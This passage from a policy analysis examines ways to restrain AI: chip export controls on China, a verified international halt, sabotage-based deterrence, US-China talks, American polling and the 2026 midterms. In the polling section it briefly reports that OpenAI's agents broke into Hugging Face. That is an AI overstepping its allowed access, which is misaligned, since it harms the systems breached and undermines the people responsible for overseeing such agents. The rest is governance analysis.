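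China's own choices may have limited sales as much as American law did. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought they were "probably many years behind" in that effort. If he is right, denying H200s withholds little that China currently wants, but the shortage of better chips still hurts it.

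Enforcement can be slow, as it was with Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer. Commerce agents spent months investigating whether it had smuggled restricted chips to China. The New York Times reported that they continued until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026. By then the allegations had become a national scandal, and Bessent had publicly blamed the department for the delay, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

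Until that month, Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. An interim rule of 16 November is meant to close this gap. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

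Congress may go further. One proposal for the annual defence bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying the best chips or renting them abroad, according to Lau and colleagues. Trump, by contrast, has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. The controls could therefore tighten or loosen considerably during a long halt in the United States. A halt would also reduce American data centres' demand for chips, giving Nvidia more reason to seek buyers abroad.

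The effect of the controls is hard to judge. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders, often with much less computing power. Without the controls, they might have caught up, or they might have had less reason to become so efficient. Scarce chips probably limit how many customers a Chinese company can serve with its own agents more than they limit the quality of its best model. Publishing the model's weights partly avoids this limit, because buyers in other countries can run the model on their own chips.

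### A verified international halt

A government that fears being overtaken could agree to restrict AI only if its rivals do the same. Leahy and Alfour argue for this approach in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for the campaign group ControlAI. They want a worldwide ban on superintelligence but call an American ban on new data centres "unilateral disarmament". Companies could respond to such a ban by improving their algorithms, using existing data centres, or building abroad. Leahy and Alfour propose agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined, backed by inspections and by penalties that rise from export controls to trade embargoes. However, they support a one-sided ban on superintelligence itself because, they argue, a system nobody can control endangers the country that builds it.

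Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed a detailed version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Members would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would make the limit ineffective. Each country would check the others' compliance. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot used nearly six times that limit to train Kimi K2.5, so the agreement would forbid training another model of even that size.

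Companies could keep running their existing models, so the agreement would do little to keep today's agents out of use. But it would remove the problem in the twelve-month example, because nobody could overtake by training a better model. The race models give a similar reason for preferring a limit that binds everyone.

Verification is the main difficulty. Barnett, who co-wrote the proposal, points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Satellite images, electricity use and sales records could also reveal hidden data centres. But chip inspectors, unlike missile inspectors, need to know what software is running. If they can't trust the monitoring hardware, the only safe option may be to switch the chips off, which would sacrifice the benefits of existing AI as well.

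Checking research would be even more intrusive. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly. He thinks this is feasible because few people can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited them for a secret programme would risk someone noticing. But researchers could move to a country outside the agreement, and the method would fail if AI systems took over most of the research. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and they expect the agreement to become less effective as AI advances.

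### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose relying on threats instead of a treaty. They argue that a country close to gaining overwhelming power through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If each side expects this, neither gains by racing for dominance. Countries could make the arrangement more stable by stating in advance what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

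The idea needs no inspectors or mutual trust, and large data centres are hard to hide. But Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments may not see how close a rival is to a breakthrough. They could miss one that came from a better algorithm, or attack because they mistook ordinary work for one. A supporter could reply that nuclear powers have also lived with poor information about each other, but those powers at least knew what a nuclear attack would look like, and there is no such agreement about a decisive advance in AI.

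A threat to bomb another nuclear power's data centres may also be hard to believe. Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would also be worried enough to punish others for cheating. That reasoning applies better to countries that have agreed to halt than to two that are still racing. Sabotage also has to come early, because destroying a data centre can interrupt training but can't eliminate a finished model whose weights have been copied elsewhere.

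The threat of sabotage would also do little to deter ordinary deployment, because no government is likely to risk a war over a foreign company selling an agent that writes software. The threat might deter a bid for superintelligence, but it would leave commercial agents to domestic law and the market.

### Talks between the United States and China

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at their September summit in Washington to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November. They also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*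 (The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, and that this would not affect their competition for AI supremacy. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua said Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua's account is compatible with Bessent's but does not include a definite commitment.

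Neither account mentions limits on training or deployment, or any inspections. Barnett recommends that the two countries begin by telling each other where their major data centres are and what their unreleased models can do. The incident channel is a more modest start because it covers accidents, not each side's progress. Mint reports that Trump told Fox News both leaders want regulations, but in September he had been reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing the American lead.

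Chips remain the main source of friction between the United States and China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting that left the dispute over export controls unresolved. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

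## What voters, experts and forecasters expect

A threatened ban deters a company only if its managers expect the government to impose it and keep it in place. Polls and elections are evidence of whether it will, because politicians find popular restrictions easier to impose and harder to drop. In 2026 polls, most Americans said that AI was moving too fast and that the government should do more to regulate it, but far fewer wanted developers to stop. The main surveys asked about developing AI rather than deploying it, so they are only indirect evidence on deployment bans. They are also all American, and opinion elsewhere may differ.

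### Slow down or stop?

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of adults held this view in a February survey, while 19% thought the pace about right, 2% thought it too slow and 16% were not sure. A late-September poll described in Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found almost the same share, with 27% content with the pace and 8% wanting it to be faster. One might have expected more alarm in the second survey, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face between the two.

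The comparison is rough because almost everyone in the September poll gave an opinion, while some of Pew's respondents were unsure. Without them, Pew's figure rises to 75%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a better test because it repeated a question from March. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from six months earlier. The breach doesn't seem to have changed general opinion much, though it may have changed views of agents in particular.

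Poll results depend more on the answers offered than on the date of the poll. In its own survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked about a pause. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which voters weighed caution against competition with China.

| Survey | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in favour |
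| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% in favour, 9% against |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |

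Support for stopping was about twice as high in the institute's survey as in Quinnipiac's, probably partly because Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to slow down instead. Nearly three-quarters of the institute's respondents also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third must have backed both that and a pause. Many people who support a "pause" may simply want more caution. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

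Quinnipiac's question about standards mentioned slower development, but most people would not notice that drawback. Concrete drawbacks change answers much more. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. A ban on agents would also take away tools that people use. About half of American adults already use chatbots, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), and support for a ban might be lower if a poll question mentioned this loss.

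The prospect of losing to China seems to influence voters less than it influences politicians. Change Research surveyed 1,741 registered voters in February 2026 for *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* and found that they preferred regulation even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. 최 reports in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* that in Quinnipiac's September poll of 1,202 adults, 69% thought it important to stay competitive with China, but 81% wanted safety to come before innovation. Some voters may not think the United States has a lead to protect. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 36% said China was more advanced in AI and only 12% said the United States was, although every frontier model since 2023 has been American by Epoch AI's measure.

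When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. A law that kept criminals from using powerful models might therefore be easier to defend politically than one that kept everyone from using agents.

### Regulation by a government that people distrust

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) said it had done too little. The sample was 1,330 adult citizens, questioned in February and March 2026, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*.

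Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults during the same weeks and found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, while 59% doubted that companies would use it responsibly. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that opinions of the government partly depend on who is in office. Democrats may want strict rules but still hesitate to give the Trump administration the power to switch off a model, especially after its dispute with Anthropic.

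People also disagree about who should be in charge. In the Annenberg survey, only 52% wanted the federal government to lead, rather than the states. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people preferred international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientists to AI companies. The Commerce Secretary ordered the 2026 shutdown and would decide on suspensions under the FRONTIER Act, but probably few of these respondents had that official in mind.

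### The midterm elections

In November 2026 the Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. About three-quarters would oppose a new one in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and that most Republicans, too, did not want one nearby.

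The NBC and CBS figures may come from the same interviews. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) reports that the polling firm SSRS interviewed tens of thousands of voters for several news outlets. The sample is large, so the random error is only 0.6 percentage points. But voters can easily say yes when asked whether something mattered to them, and the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher.

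Opposition to data centres is weak evidence of support for a ban on agents, because most objections are to the buildings rather than to AI. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article by survey researchers in The Conversation, describes an August poll of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When the researchers asked people to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned environmental damage, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

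Money may matter more than those answers suggest. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% cited electricity costs as a reason to oppose a local data centre, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*, though people often agree with a reason a pollster offers that they would not have volunteered. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) also connects anger about data centres to the general cost of living. If that is right, developers would reduce the anger by paying for their own power supply, even if they deployed more agents than before.

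Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that The Conversation counts as limiting data centres. The count includes a 180-day moratorium in Maine and what the article calls an outright ban on construction in Ohio, but also a Kansas measure about battery storage. Construction limits do not stop a company from selling agents that run in existing data centres or in another state. Over several years, they could raise the price of computing and so limit how widely companies deploy agents.

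The election results do not show that the issue of data centres won seats. In a survey from August, The Conversation's researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. Other grievances against Republicans could explain that correlation. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on data centres among battleground voters. The figure is from a Hart Research poll released by Climate Power, a campaign group with an interest in showing that the issue helps Democrats.

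### Why support has not become law

Public support for a law is often not enough to pass it. In 2013 the Senate blocked wider background checks for gun buyers, although about nine in ten Americans supported them in polls. A majority of senators voted in favour, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The Democrats' 56 seats in the new Senate are four short of that, so even an AI bill that President Trump was willing to sign would need some Republican votes.

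Trump has little public support on AI to lose, since 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of the issue, the Associated Press reports. But only 23% of respondents in the same poll said the Democrats would handle AI better, while 21% chose the Republicans and 39% neither, according to Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works with the Annenberg Public Policy Center, sees an opportunity for whichever party can convince the public that its approach is right. A politician might instead conclude that voters who trust neither party will not punish one for doing nothing.

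Broad support for "regulation" also hides disagreements. A voter who wants companies to publish test results and one who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence can give a pollster the same answer. Congress has to choose between such policies, and Axios lists the AI Guardrails Act, the Secure AI Development Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act among its options. The polls are clearer about what voters would reject. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), overriding state AI laws was the least popular of several policies tested, and voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. The institute campaigns for such standards and published the poll itself, so its choice of alternatives deserves some suspicion.

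Rivalries within Congress could cause further delay. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some future committee chairs opposed one because it might take over part of their work. In the Senate, Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. But more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to investigate incidents.

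States may act before the federal government does. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more state governments, and a Senate filibuster or presidential veto can't stop a state bill. A state can't easily withdraw a model from the whole country, but leaving several large states, or selling a different product in each, would be expensive for developers.

### What to expect from Washington

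Many people who want limits do not expect them to work. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, a majority expected someone to develop superhuman AI, though some thought the government or technical obstacles would prevent it. Pointer wrote in October that none of the AI bills before Congress was likely to advance soon. The elections have since improved the prospects for hearings and investigations more than for a new law, because Trump can still veto legislation.

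Predictions about new legislation can also miss what the executive branch does under existing law. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline. A forecaster could have confidently predicted on 2 June that Congress would not pass a licensing law that month and still have misjudged the risk to Anthropic.

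A forecast helps a company only if it treats different kinds of government intervention separately. Congress would have to pass a licensing law, but officials have already halted a model under existing law. Nationalisation would probably need a new law and an enormous amount of money. The government AI project that Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted for 2027 or 2028 could happen without the government buying or seizing any company.

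### When a company would believe the threat

Suppose a new agent would earn its developer $10 million a day in profit. The developer sees a 20% chance that Congress will pass a law allowing suspensions during the agent's first year on sale, and a 10% chance that officials would then suspend this agent for 45 days. The combined chance is 2%, and the suspension would cost $450 million, so the expected loss is $9 million, less than one day's profit. If officials already have the power to suspend agents, the expected loss rises to $45 million. A bill that may never pass therefore deters the developer much less than a power officials have already used, even if the bill is popular and the power is not.

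A believable threat makes a product safer only if the company can avoid the penalty by behaving well. If officials suspended 10% of agents with weak safeguards and 8% of those with strong ones, strong safeguards would reduce the developer's expected losses by only $9 million. If the rates were 30% and 1%, the reduction would be about $130 million. Published criteria would help widen the gap between the two rates, as would officials who could tell a serious weakness from a trivial one.

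The government must also be able to carry out its threat. In 2026 the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, said his state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The campaign group Public Citizen then found that officials were still issuing some, and the state had to shut down its automatic system. To enforce a ban on AI agents, a government would need inspectors with access to the developer's servers, or at least a reliable way to learn what runs on them.

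Governments can more easily carry out a threat to restrict an AI product before many people depend on it. Commerce acted against Fable when few customers depended on it. An order a year later might have disrupted the work of many people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. A developer that expects officials to avoid such disruption has a reason to sign up customers quickly. Review before release removes that advantage, because the company cannot first build up a large group of users who would object.

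Managers also have to guess how long a restriction would last. The 2026 order ended after 18 days, which a company with other products to sell can bear. A president can change a policy that rests on his orders at any time, and Trump's term ends in January 2029, within the planning period for data centres that companies are building now. A statute would be a more durable threat, since repealing it would take another vote in Congress. It would deter more if both parties had voted for it, because companies could not then expect it to be repealed after the next election.
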